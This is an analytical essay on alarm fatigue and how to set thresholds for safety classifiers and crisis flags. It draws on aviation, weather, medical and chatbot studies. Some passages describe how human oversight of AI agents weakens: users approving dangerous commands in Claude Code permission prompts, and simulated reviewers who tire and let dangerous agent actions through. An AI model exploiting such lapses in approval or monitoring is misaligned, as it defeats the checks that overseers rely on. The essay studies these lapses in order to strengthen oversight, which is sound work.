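Air traffic controllers work with an alarm that warns when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 of these alerts to see whether false ones had made controllers ignore true ones or respond to them late. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28 to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming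 too close.

The conference version compared only five facilities, so the study could have missed a small effect. It still shows that nearly half the alarms can be false without obvious harm, at least when the people receiving them are experts watching the same aircraft on radar. However, controllers relied more on the alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise.

Most people who receive a tornado warning have no radar and little training. About three in four warnings in the United States are false alarms, a precision of about 25%. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false warnings. Holding other factors constant, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. False alarms and the length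 of advance warning had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by lowering its warning threshold, which would detect more tornadoes but cause more false alarms, or by raising it.

However, casualty figures don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked residents what they had done, within a month of each event. People in counties with a higher share of false warnings were less likely to have taken shelter or any other protective action. Yet they did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. A person's rating also did not predict what they did. If people weren't aware of the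 false alarms, it is unclear how these changed their behaviour, and some other feature of those counties may be responsible. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that neither the actual share of false warnings in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But the share of false warnings varied little between counties. It averaged 87 to 88%, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning in five years had been false. The surveys therefore leave open whether people would respond better to warnings that were usually right.

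Studies of mobile phone alerts have an enormous number of observations, but they are also hard to interpret, because responses can weaken even without false alarms. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, in *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, followed 17 million devices through more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. Ukrainians took shelter quickly at first, but the response weakened over time. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* reports that during the 2024 wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile, people evacuated immediately after the first alerts, but later messages had less and less effect. Some of the Chileans who ignored the later messages had presumably already left, and Ukrainians may have learned which alerts meant danger for their own street.

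### Judging an AI system by its mistakes

The experiments so far treat all false alarms alike. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested whether a false alarm's severity and timing matter. They had 364 people play either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. For some participants it made no mistakes, and for the rest it wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. An earlier group of volunteers had rated how severe each mistake was.

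Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the high-severity conditions and 3.27 in the low-severity ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one," one participant wrote. When the mistake came first, some participants said the correct answers afterwards had won their trust.

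The differences between pairs of conditions were significant only for the military role, and the combined effect of severity and timing weakened once the researchers left out the people who saw no mistake (p = 0.08). Participants also rated their trust right after the last image, so a late mistake was fresh in their minds and the system had no chance to regain trust. They never had to act on that trust. Still, the result suggests that a classifier shouldn't be judged by its false positive rate alone. Two systems that make the same number of mistakes can lose very different amounts of trust if one wrongly flags a recipe and the other wrongly sends a frightening message to someone's mother.

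In its manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks for approval before running commands on a user's computer. These prompts resemble an alarm with an extremely low threshold, since most of the commands are probably safe. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

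A high approval rate, like a high override rate for medication alerts, can reflect sound judgment as well as inattention. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they read some requests. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

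To test users' attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier given the same commands blocked 89% of them.

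The drop from 17% to 5% looks like alarm fatigue, although testers who approve prompts without reading them may also be more likely to get past 50 prompts. Even early in a session, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command, so a long run of prompts can't have caused most of the failure. They may have brought the habit from other software. They were also working in a test environment, with no files of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing the prompts with its classifier. Real users might do better, but they would have to do much better before anyone could rely on a prompt to stop a dangerous command.

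### How far the hospital comparison goes

A paid reviewer who reads flagged conversations is in much the same position as a nurse, with a steady stream of alarms, most of which probably need no action, and other cases waiting. A reviewer can also check a flag by reading the conversation, so the likely harm from low precision is delay, as it was for the students with the gauge. But a reviewer who dismisses a flag may never hear what happened to the user, whereas a nurse who walks into the room soon finds out whether the child is all right. Reviewers therefore have less chance to develop the intuition that served the Philadelphia nurses well. The comparison with Anthropic's testers is less flattering, but it isn't quite fair, because reviewers know that spotting danger is their job.

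Parents and trusted contacts are more like people who receive tornado warnings. They may get two or three alerts in a year, or none, which is too few to cause the alarm fatigue seen in hospitals and too few to show how precise the system is. If half of all alerts are correct, one family in four will find that its first two were both false. That family may reasonably stop trusting the system, while a family whose first two were correct may trust it completely. The FAccT experiment suggests that a single bad mistake could strongly affect a family's trust, particularly if it is the most recent one. But a parent can often check an alert by talking to the child, which is a small burden compared with the harm of ignoring a true alert.

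The comparison is weakest for the chatbot user, who is both the subject of the alarm and its recipient. A nurse has to work out whether an alarm is false, but a user whose chemistry homework triggers a refusal already knows that it is, and can form an opinion of the classifier from only a few examples. Compliance means little in this case because the system has already acted, and the user can only accept the refusal, reword the request or go elsewhere. A user shown a crisis banner does have to decide whether to seek help, and may decide wrongly, since people in danger sometimes think they don't need it.

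Members of the public can delete a warning app, whereas nurses and air traffic controllers can't choose another monitor, and participants in the laboratory experiments had no way to leave. *Check or reject?* (von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that people will use a warning app only if they trust it, and that trust depends on the number of false alarms. Many Claude Code users have opted out of at least some of its permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A study of how carefully users read their prompts would leave out anyone who had switched them off.

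## Calculating a threshold when false alarms weaken the response

People usually choose a threshold by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the benefit of catching a real case. This assumes that someone responds to every alarm, but nurses and people approving computer commands don't always respond. Adding a response rate to the calculation takes little algebra and can change the threshold substantially.

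### The standard cost rule

Suppose a conversation has probability *p* of being a real case. Write *c* for the cost of a false alarm and *B* for the benefit of catching a real case, in any common unit. An alarm gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth raising when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*c*. That rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *B*).

*B* is easy to overstate. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a harm of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, and 5 to an unneeded intervention. The benefit of catching the disease is 95 − 15 = 80, because treatment doesn't undo all the harm. The doctor should therefore intervene when the risk exceeds 5/(5 + 80), or about 5.9%. Likewise, calling the police about possible violence prevents only some of it, and *B* should include only that part.

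*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same reasoning to a bank that can refuse a credit card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a thief gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, and a $100 payment when it exceeds about 15%. It can be rational to block something that is very probably harmless, which is also the logic of Anthropic's safety margin.

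The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the conversations scored 0.2 are real cases. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as moderators and found that the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right ranged from 0.127 to 0.368. The worst model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a gap of only 0.030 on harmful items but was overconfident by 0.730 on the harmless items it flagged. Accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the strongest guard models it tested gave comparatively unreliable probabilities.

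A classifier calibrated on one mix of cases can give the wrong probabilities on another. Elkan proves a correction for when only the base rate has changed. In a test set where half the examples are dangerous, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. In a service where one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, the same score means odds of 99 to 999, or about a 9% chance, and a score of 0.8 means about 0.4%. Comparing uncorrected scores with *c*/(*c* + *B*) would therefore flag far too many conversations.

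The remaining assumption is that the value of one alarm doesn't depend on how many others there are. Alarm fatigue breaks it.

### Letting the response depend on precision

From here on, *r* stands for the response rate instead of recall, and π stands for precision. Suppose that people answer a share *r*(π) of their alarms, that this share rises with precision, and that an unanswered alarm helps nobody. If a threshold produces TP true alarms and FP false ones, its total value is

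*V* = *r*(π) · *B* · TP − *c* · FP.

If we lower the threshold just enough to flag one more conversation, that conversation has probability *p* of being a true alarm. On average, flagging it adds *p* true alarms, worth *rBp*, and 1 − *p* false alarms, which cause a loss of *c*(1 − *p*).

An extra alarm also changes the precision of the whole stream. If there were already *N* alarms, precision moves by about (*p* − π)/*N*, and the response rate moves by *r*′(*p* − π)/*N*, where *r*′ is the slope of *r*. This change applies to all π*N* true alarms, so its total effect is *r*′*B*π(*p* − π). *N* cancels because in a larger service one extra alarm changes the response rate less, but the change applies to more true alarms.

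The conversation is worth flagging if these effects add up to more than zero:

*rBp* − *c*(1 − *p*) + *r*′*B*π(*p* − π) > 0.

Solving for the break-even probability gives the cut-off

*p*\* = (*c* + *r*′*B*π²) / (*rB* + *c* + *r*′*B*π).

If people answer every alarm whatever its precision, then *r* = 1 and *r*′ = 0, and the cut-off is *c*/(*c* + *B*) again.

The formula sets the threshold at a weighted average of two numbers. One is *c*/(*c* + *rB*), the standard threshold adjusted for alarms that nobody answers. The other is π, the precision of the alarms people already receive. The more steeply the response falls as precision drops, the closer the threshold moves to π. Every flagged case scores at or above the threshold, so precision can't be lower than the threshold, and a response that depends on precision can only raise the best threshold.

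Suppose that false alarms do no direct harm (*c* = 0) and that people match their response rate to precision (*r* = π), as most of the students in the cockpit experiment did. The cut-off is then π/2, which is 25% if half of all alarms are real. A conversation with a 20% chance of being a crisis should therefore go unflagged, because flagging it would on average lose more responses to other true alarms than it would gain for this one.

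*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, if probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1, a common measure combining precision and recall, is half the best achievable F1. It also notes the strange consequence that a case with a probability of 0.1 gets flagged if it is the most suspicious in its batch, but not if most of the others are at 0.5. The response-dependent cut-off has the same property, so whether a person in distress triggers an alarm would depend partly on who else was using the service. This may be efficient, but it would be hard to explain to the person's family.

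In practice, it is better and easier to calculate *V* at every available threshold and choose the threshold where *V* is highest than to solve for *p*\* directly, because π itself depends on the threshold. This also works when the response drops suddenly at some level of precision, as it might if people weigh the payoffs as the participants in Getty and colleagues' study did. The slope is useless at that level, and the best choice may be the lowest threshold that keeps precision above it.

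These results come from a model rather than from data, and they depend on an assumed *r* and on people responding to true and false alarms at the same rate. But the Illinois students who could check a gauge agreed with a much larger share of the true alarms than of the false ones. When people can check alarms this way, *r* should be the response rate to true alarms, which may hardly fall at all.

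### Two settings compared

This example uses the same hypothetical chatbot service, with 1,000 real crises in 1,000,000 conversations. Setting A is the earlier low threshold, with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Setting B is a high threshold with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, half the rate assumed earlier for a raised threshold.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 950 | 800 |
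| False alarms | 19,980 | 999 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 44% |
| Crises answered if people answer every alarm | 950 | 800 |
| Crises answered if response rate equals precision | 43 | 356 |

Setting A leads to more answered crises only if people respond to its alarms at more than 84% (800/950) of the rate at setting B, even though its alarms are only about a tenth as likely to be real. Nurses who could recognise the important alarms might manage that, but people who match their response rate to precision would respond at only about a tenth of the setting B rate.

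The last row also shows why some real cases should go unflagged under this model. If setting B flagged another 100 conversations, each with a 10% chance of being a crisis, the classifier would catch ten more crises, but precision would fall from 44% to 43% and the number answered would drop from 356 to 345.

If catching a crisis is worth 1,000 false alarms, the standard cut-off is about 0.1%. That equals the base rate, so the service would flag every conversation more suspicious than average. With probability matching, the cut-off calculated at setting B's precision is about 22%.

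A low threshold can be easier to justify with a real classifier. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. To identify 90% of the deaths, it had to flag 37 of every 100 patients, with a precision of 26%. When it flagged only ten of every 100, it identified 52% of the deaths, with a precision of 55%. The low threshold would lead to more answered cases if the response rate were at least 58% of the rate at the high threshold. That is much more plausible than 84%, because precision only halves. In a second set of hospitals, however, identifying 90% of deaths meant flagging 75 of every 100 patients, so the comparison has to be redone wherever the model is used.

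### How many alarms reviewers can read

Human reviewers can read only a limited number of flags. Suppose the million conversations arrive over ten days and the reviewers can read 200 flags a day. Setting B produces about 180 flags a day, 80 of them real, and the reviewers read them all. Setting A produces about 2,093 flags a day. If the reviewers pick 200 of these at random, they reach about nine real crises, and roughly 90% of the flags go unread. Ndichu and colleagues call this share the uninvestigated rate and treat it as a sign of alarm fatigue.

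The order of the queue matters as much as the threshold. If reviewers start with the highest scores, they first read everything that setting B would have flagged, so they do no worse under setting A. A low threshold is therefore less harmful than it looks if the queue is well sorted and everyone accepts that the bottom of it will go unread.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity, rather than a precision target, determines the false positive rate in practice. If reviewers can read 200 of 100,000 daily conversations, the false positive rate can be at most 0.2%. This estimate assumes every flag is false, which is nearly right when misuse is very rare. At setting B, real crises take up 80 of the 200 reviews, so the allowable rate is closer to 0.12%. There may be no threshold that achieves the required rate. If 1% of harmless conversations get the highest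 possible score, any threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 1%.

When several classifiers send flags to the same team, the limit applies to their combined output. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, gives the example of seven detectors that each have a 10% false-alarm budget and together send 47% of cases to review. Precision should probably be calculated over the combined output too, since a reviewer who has lost patience with one kind of flag may review the next kind less carefully.

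Flagging just enough people to fill capacity isn't always best, either. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm flags people who might need a service, and the flag encourages them to ask for it. In one example with 100 people, 10% of unflagged people and 60% of flagged people ask, and staff serve those who ask in random order. With 40 places, the service should flag the top 60 people, which fills every place. With ten places, it should flag the top 30, even though this generates 25 requests. Flagging nobody would also fill the ten places, but the people served would be no needier than average. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight hospitals, common ways of choosing a threshold lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best one. Chan and colleagues treat the effect of a flag on behaviour as fixed, so any effect of alarm fatigue would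 be additional.

Adding capacity to respond to alarms has diminishing returns. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated a programme at Stanford Hospital in which a model picks out patients at high risk of dying within a year, so that doctors can discuss wishes for care with them. The ward admitted about nine patients a day. With time for one discussion a day, the programme achieved just under half of the best-case benefit, and with time for five it achieved nearly all of it. But the simulation counted only true alarms against this limit, so a real ward, where false alarms also take up doctors' time, would need more capacity. A follow-up clinic that reached half of the missed patients added more benefit than one extra discussion a day in hospital. A chatbot company short of reviewers might similarly gain more from a second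 chance to catch a case, such as a check on the user's next conversation, than from adding reviewers.

Reviewers don't have to read every flag if the system acts automatically on the clearest ones. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds and sends only the cases between them to people. If the aim is accuracy and reviewers can read only a fixed number of cases, they should take those with probabilities closest to 50%. When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, by the same reasoning, they should instead take cases with probabilities around *c*/(*c* + *B*), where automatic decisions have the highest expected loss.

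### Weather warnings and decision curves

Weather forecasters reached a similar model more than twenty years ago. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns dollar values to the fable. Six villagers who run to the hill lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total, and a wolf kills $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings might then be false, but the villagers stopped responding when about 67% were.

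As the simplest case, Roulston and Smith then set compliance equal to the threshold, so if forecasters warn at a probability of 30%, 30% of people comply. They assumed that forecast probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. When acting costs very little compared with the loss, the standard rule puts the threshold near zero, but theirs puts it at about 58%. They noted that the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

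Their model differs from the response-dependent cut-off in two ways. A warning burdens people only if they obey it, and compliance depends on the threshold rather than on precision. The second difference matters a good deal. With the same even spread of probabilities and false alarms that impose no direct burden, a response rate equal to precision gives a threshold of 33%. Roulston and Smith chose their assumption for its simplicity, while the cockpit experiment gives some support for matching the response to precision. Both assumptions are plausible, but one gives a threshold almost twice as high as the other. Either could justify raising a threshold that is near zero, but neither is reliable enough to determine exactly how far.

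Roulston and Smith also considered rare events, for which confident forecasts are uncommon. People who are very intolerant of false alarms act only on near-certain warnings, and hardly any exist for rare events, so raising the threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5%. The reduction is largest, at over 50%, when confident forecasts are common and people are only mildly intolerant. Setting B looks good partly because its invented classifier can find 80% of crises with 44% precision. A weaker classifier may have no such setting, in which case no threshold will help much.

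Medical researchers compare thresholds with a different tool, decision curve analysis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) starts with a doctor who would order at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor's cut-off is a 10% risk, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit is the number of true alarms minus the weighted number of false ones, and at this cut-off each false alarm counts as one ninth of a true one. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of cut-offs.

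If catching one crisis is worth 99 false alarms, setting B has the higher net benefit, 790 to 748, but if it is worth 199, setting A is better, 850 to 795. The two settings are equal at about 127 false alarms, so choosing between them only requires judging whether catching a crisis is worth more or less than that.

Vickers and colleagues include the effectiveness of treatment in the cut-off, and a constant response rate could be included the same way. A response rate that falls as precision falls can't be, because it differs between settings A and B, while the curve applies a single exchange rate to both. Multiplying each setting's true alarms by its own response rate before drawing the curve solves this. If people answered 80% of alarms at setting A and all of them at setting B, they would answer 760 crises at A and 800 at B, and no exchange rate could make A the better setting.

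Translating a cut-off into workload also makes it easier to judge. *A Prognostic Model for Critically Ill Children* describes its 7.5% cut-off as suitable for hospitals that can manage 22.7% of critical care admissions in a high-acuity area and tolerate five wrong referrals for each right one. That ratio is an average over all referred children. A small change in the cut-off would affect only the children close to it, and among them about twelve referrals are wrong for each right one.

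### When a miss would be catastrophic

Many people will object that some misses are too harmful to weigh against false alarms. If a classifier screens for help with biological weapons, a single miss might contribute to thousands of deaths, and no plausible number of false alarms is as bad. The boy in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, makes a milder version of this argument when he defends his warnings to villagers who keep finding no wolf.

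The objection succeeds under the standard rule, because the threshold *c*/(*c* + *B*) falls towards zero as *B* grows, so the system should flag nearly everything. Turan (2026) shows this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files. When Turan counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the policy with the lowest loss was to send almost every action to a human.

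The objection is weaker when the response depends on precision, because an ignored alarm loses the same *B* as a missed one. As *B* grows, the cut-off approaches *r*′π²/(*r* + *r*′π), which doesn't depend on *B*. Setting *c*, the direct loss from a false alarm, to zero gives the same cut-off, which is again π/2 with probability matching. The two settings illustrate this, assuming that people answer every alarm at setting B.

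| Share of alarms answered at setting A | False alarms that one answered crisis must be worth for setting A to be better |
|---|---|
| 100% | 127 |
| 95% | 185 |
| 90% | 345 |
| 85% | 2,531 |
| 84% | No number is enough |

Turan simulated a related effect with a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer stayed fresh for 50 reviews, 39% of dangerous actions got through if the system escalated every action, and 22% got through if it escalated 72% of actions. For reviewers who tired sooner, the best escalation rate was 64%. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. About two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, so these percentages don't apply to a service where one conversation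 in 1,000 is dangerous.

A good objection is that people may respond to the stakes as well as to precision. The Philadelphia nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms far faster than other alarms. A specialist who knows that a flag could mean a weapons attack may read every one carefully even if 99% are false. In that case *r* stays flat, *r*′ is close to zero, and a very low threshold is right. But this works only if the specialist can tell those flags from others. A company that wants to justify a low threshold by the size of the catastrophe should give that danger its own alarm and its own reviewers, and check that the reviewers still respond.

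The complaint that *B* is unknowable is harder to answer. When Jung and colleagues varied each of their costs by 10%, the lowest achievable expected cost per patient ranged from about $15,800 to $19,300. But estimates of the harm from a biological attack could easily differ by a factor of 1,000. A break-even figure like 127 is useful if every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of it. Otherwise, the calculation can't settle the matter, and whoever chooses the threshold is making a value judgment that they ought to state openly.

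### Unmeasured responses and automatic blocks

The response rate is also largely unknown. Roulston and Smith called the link between warning thresholds and compliance "poorly understood", and few organisations that run safety classifiers are likely to have measured the rate at more than one threshold. The rate also depends on more than precision. In *False alarms and near misses*, a briefing note on public warnings, Mackie (2023) reports that after a single false alarm, people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the false alarm happened. A company might therefore raise *r* by explaining its mistakes, without changing the threshold.

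Because of this, using the model to find a break-even point is safer than calculating an exact cut-off from a guessed curve. Deciding whether responses at setting A would fall below 84% of those at setting B takes much less evidence than estimating the slope of *r*. If there isn't enough evidence to decide even that, a trial at both settings would be more informative than further calculation.

Some escalations don't need a response. When a classifier blocks a request, the block works whether or not the user trusts it, so *r* = 1 and *r*′ = 0, and the standard rule applies. A very large *B* then justifies a very low threshold. Elkan's bank is in this position because it can refuse a payment without anyone's cooperation.

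Distrust still does harm in this case, but it enters the calculation elsewhere. Users who learn to reword their requests reduce recall, and users who leave make each false alarm more harmful, as the annoyed customer does for the bank. The harm probably varies from one false alarm to the next, since a user may ignore one wrong refusal but cancel a subscription after the tenth. The *c* in the rule should therefore be the harm from one more false alarm at the current rate, not the average harm from all of them. If the average is 1 but the harm from the next one is 5, and *B* is 95, using the higher figure raises the cut-off from about 1% to 5%.

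## Measuring precision, recall and the response to alarms

The figures for settings A and B were invented, but a company choosing a real threshold has to measure precision, recall and the response rate. Precision is the easiest to measure, because staff can label a random sample of flags and count the real cases. Recall is much harder, because the missed cases are among the conversations that nobody looked at.

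### Finding the cases that the classifier missed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show why that word is too vague. They ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million human-labelled comments. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Since 94% of the comments were harmless, a filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate.

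Suppose the hypothetical chatbot service uses setting B, and reviewers label all 1,799 flags and find 800 real crises. Another 200 crises are among the 998,201 unflagged conversations, but the company doesn't know that. If staff label 10,000 unflagged conversations at random, they will find about two crises. Scaling two up to all the unflagged conversations gives the right answer of 200 misses, and so a recall of 80%. But finding two is compatible with about 24 to 720 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 53% to 97%.

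Stratified sampling usually gives a better estimate from the same number of labels. Staff sort the unflagged conversations into bands by score and label a random sample from each band. They then multiply the share of real cases in each sample by the size of its band and add up the results. Bands that mix real and harmless cases, usually those with middling scores, need the heaviest sampling. Staff can identify these bands with a small first round of labels. Wei and colleagues found in simulations that this saved up to half the labelling. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide every label. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a classifier of notes from meetings with firms. Labelling 60 items from each of ten bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

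The chatbot service could use 4,000 of its 10,000 labels on conversations with mid-range scores, which setting A would flag but setting B does not.

| Band | Conversations | Labelled | Crises found | Estimated crises | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,799 | 1,799 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Middling scores | 19,131 | 4,000 | 31 | 148 | 100–200 |
| Low scores | 979,070 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0–490 |

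The company now has a useful estimate for the middling band, but recall could still be anywhere from about 54% to 89%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low band, which is so large that finding no crises in a sample of 6,000 conversations doesn't rule out hundreds in the whole band.

Pinterest gets more labels by having a language model do most of the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the daily share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. It labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for a typical policy. Sampling high-scoring items more heavily raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, and the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

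The labelling model's own false positives then become a problem. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positives are wrong. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with a standard formula:

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *s* is the labelling model's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The correction is unreliable when *f* is much larger than the true share, as it would be in the chatbot service's low band, where only about 0.005% of conversations are crises.

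People can check the model's positives instead. If the model read 200,000 low-scoring conversations, it would pick out about 200 harmless ones and ten crises, and staff could read all 210. They would then estimate about 49 crises in the low band and recall of about 80%, with a range of roughly 76 to 85%. This assumes the model misses nothing. If it misses the same veiled language as the classifier, recall will look better than it is, so people should also read some conversations that both systems passed. Reading unflagged private conversations is an intrusion, which is a reason to keep the sample people read small and remove names from it.

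### When the labellers disagree

These estimates assume each label is correct, but experts often disagree about what counts as a crisis. In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), four experts sorted 206 messages into six kinds of crisis or none. Each pair of experts agreed on 58 to 72% of the messages. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. They also often disagreed about risk-taking, but seldom confused the other categories. A classifier for suicidal talk can therefore have much more reliable labels than one for general distress.

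A detailed scoring guide helps raters agree. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained six clinicians to rate chatbots' replies in 90 simulated conversations, and agreement reached 0.77. Even so, a quarter of the ratings were not unanimous among the three clinicians who rated each conversation. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

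Clinicians struggle to agree on when a conversation went wrong. In *DistressBench* (2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues found agreement of 0.64 among clinicians who judged a chatbot's final reply, but about 0.03 when clinicians judged the same conversations turn by turn. Labels may be good enough to show that a conversation needed escalation, but not which message should have triggered it.

Labellers can agree on most cases and still produce very different base rates. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three AI models check the same 3,000 items for crises. The models disagreed on only 6.8% of the items, but one labelled 486 items (16.2%) as crises and another labelled 321 (10.7%). If a classifier caught 300 of the items that both of these models had labelled as crises, its recall would be 62% measured against the first model's labels and 93% against the second's.

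A company should have several people label each doubtful case, record the disputed ones separately, and calculate recall with and without them. If the two recall figures lead to different thresholds, the company needs to settle its definition of a crisis before collecting more data.

### What suicide prediction shows about precision

Medicine has long experience with predicting rare outcomes. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms identified 45 to 82% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm, and wrongly flagged 5 to 9% of everyone else. Precision was only 6 to 17%.

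To show the effect of the base rate, Spittal and colleagues considered an algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag a real case as a non-case, which is slightly better than their pooled results. Among people who have left hospital after self-harm, about 16% harm themselves again within a year, so precision would be 66%. About 2% of the same group die by suicide, so precision for that outcome would be 17%. In the general population, where the yearly suicide rate is about 0.01%, only one flag in a thousand would be correct.

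Many studies hide this problem by testing on samples with far too many real cases. One Turkish study in the review compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy controls. Cases made up 45% of its sample, and precision was 83.5%. A South Korean study of suicide in the general population had a precision of 0.3%. The Korean algorithm was less accurate, but its precision would have been about 72% if cases had also made up 45% of its sample.

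The same inflation occurs in chatbot research. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports a crisis trigger with 80.7% recall, a 3.05% false positive rate and 96% precision, and concludes that the high precision reduces alert fatigue for human supervisors. Those figures imply a test set with about as many crises as normal conversations. If only 0.1% of conversations were crises, the trigger's precision would be about 2.6%, and supervisors would see about 38 false alarms for each crisis detected.

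Researchers disagree about whether suicide prediction is useful. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, because they found five models that performed well on new data. But researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new data, and had checked calibration for only 15 when developing them. The two reviews' conclusions are also closer than they seem, because a model can rank people well and still have low precision. A precision of 10% may be good enough for a friendly phone call but far too low for admitting someone to hospital against their will.

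A crisis classifier detects what people are saying now, which is easier than predicting what they will do over the next year. But a flag is evidence about a conversation, and a company that treats it as a forecast of suicide is relying on the kind of prediction that has done badly in medicine.

### Test sets, live traffic and uneven errors

A test set can also be misleading when its harmless cases differ from those the classifier will process in use. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) ran one detector at the same threshold on two sets of harmless conversations, and it flagged 24.8% of one set and 84.4% of the other. At a threshold high enough to cut the false positive rate to 4.9%, the detector caught only 18.1% of unsafe conversations.

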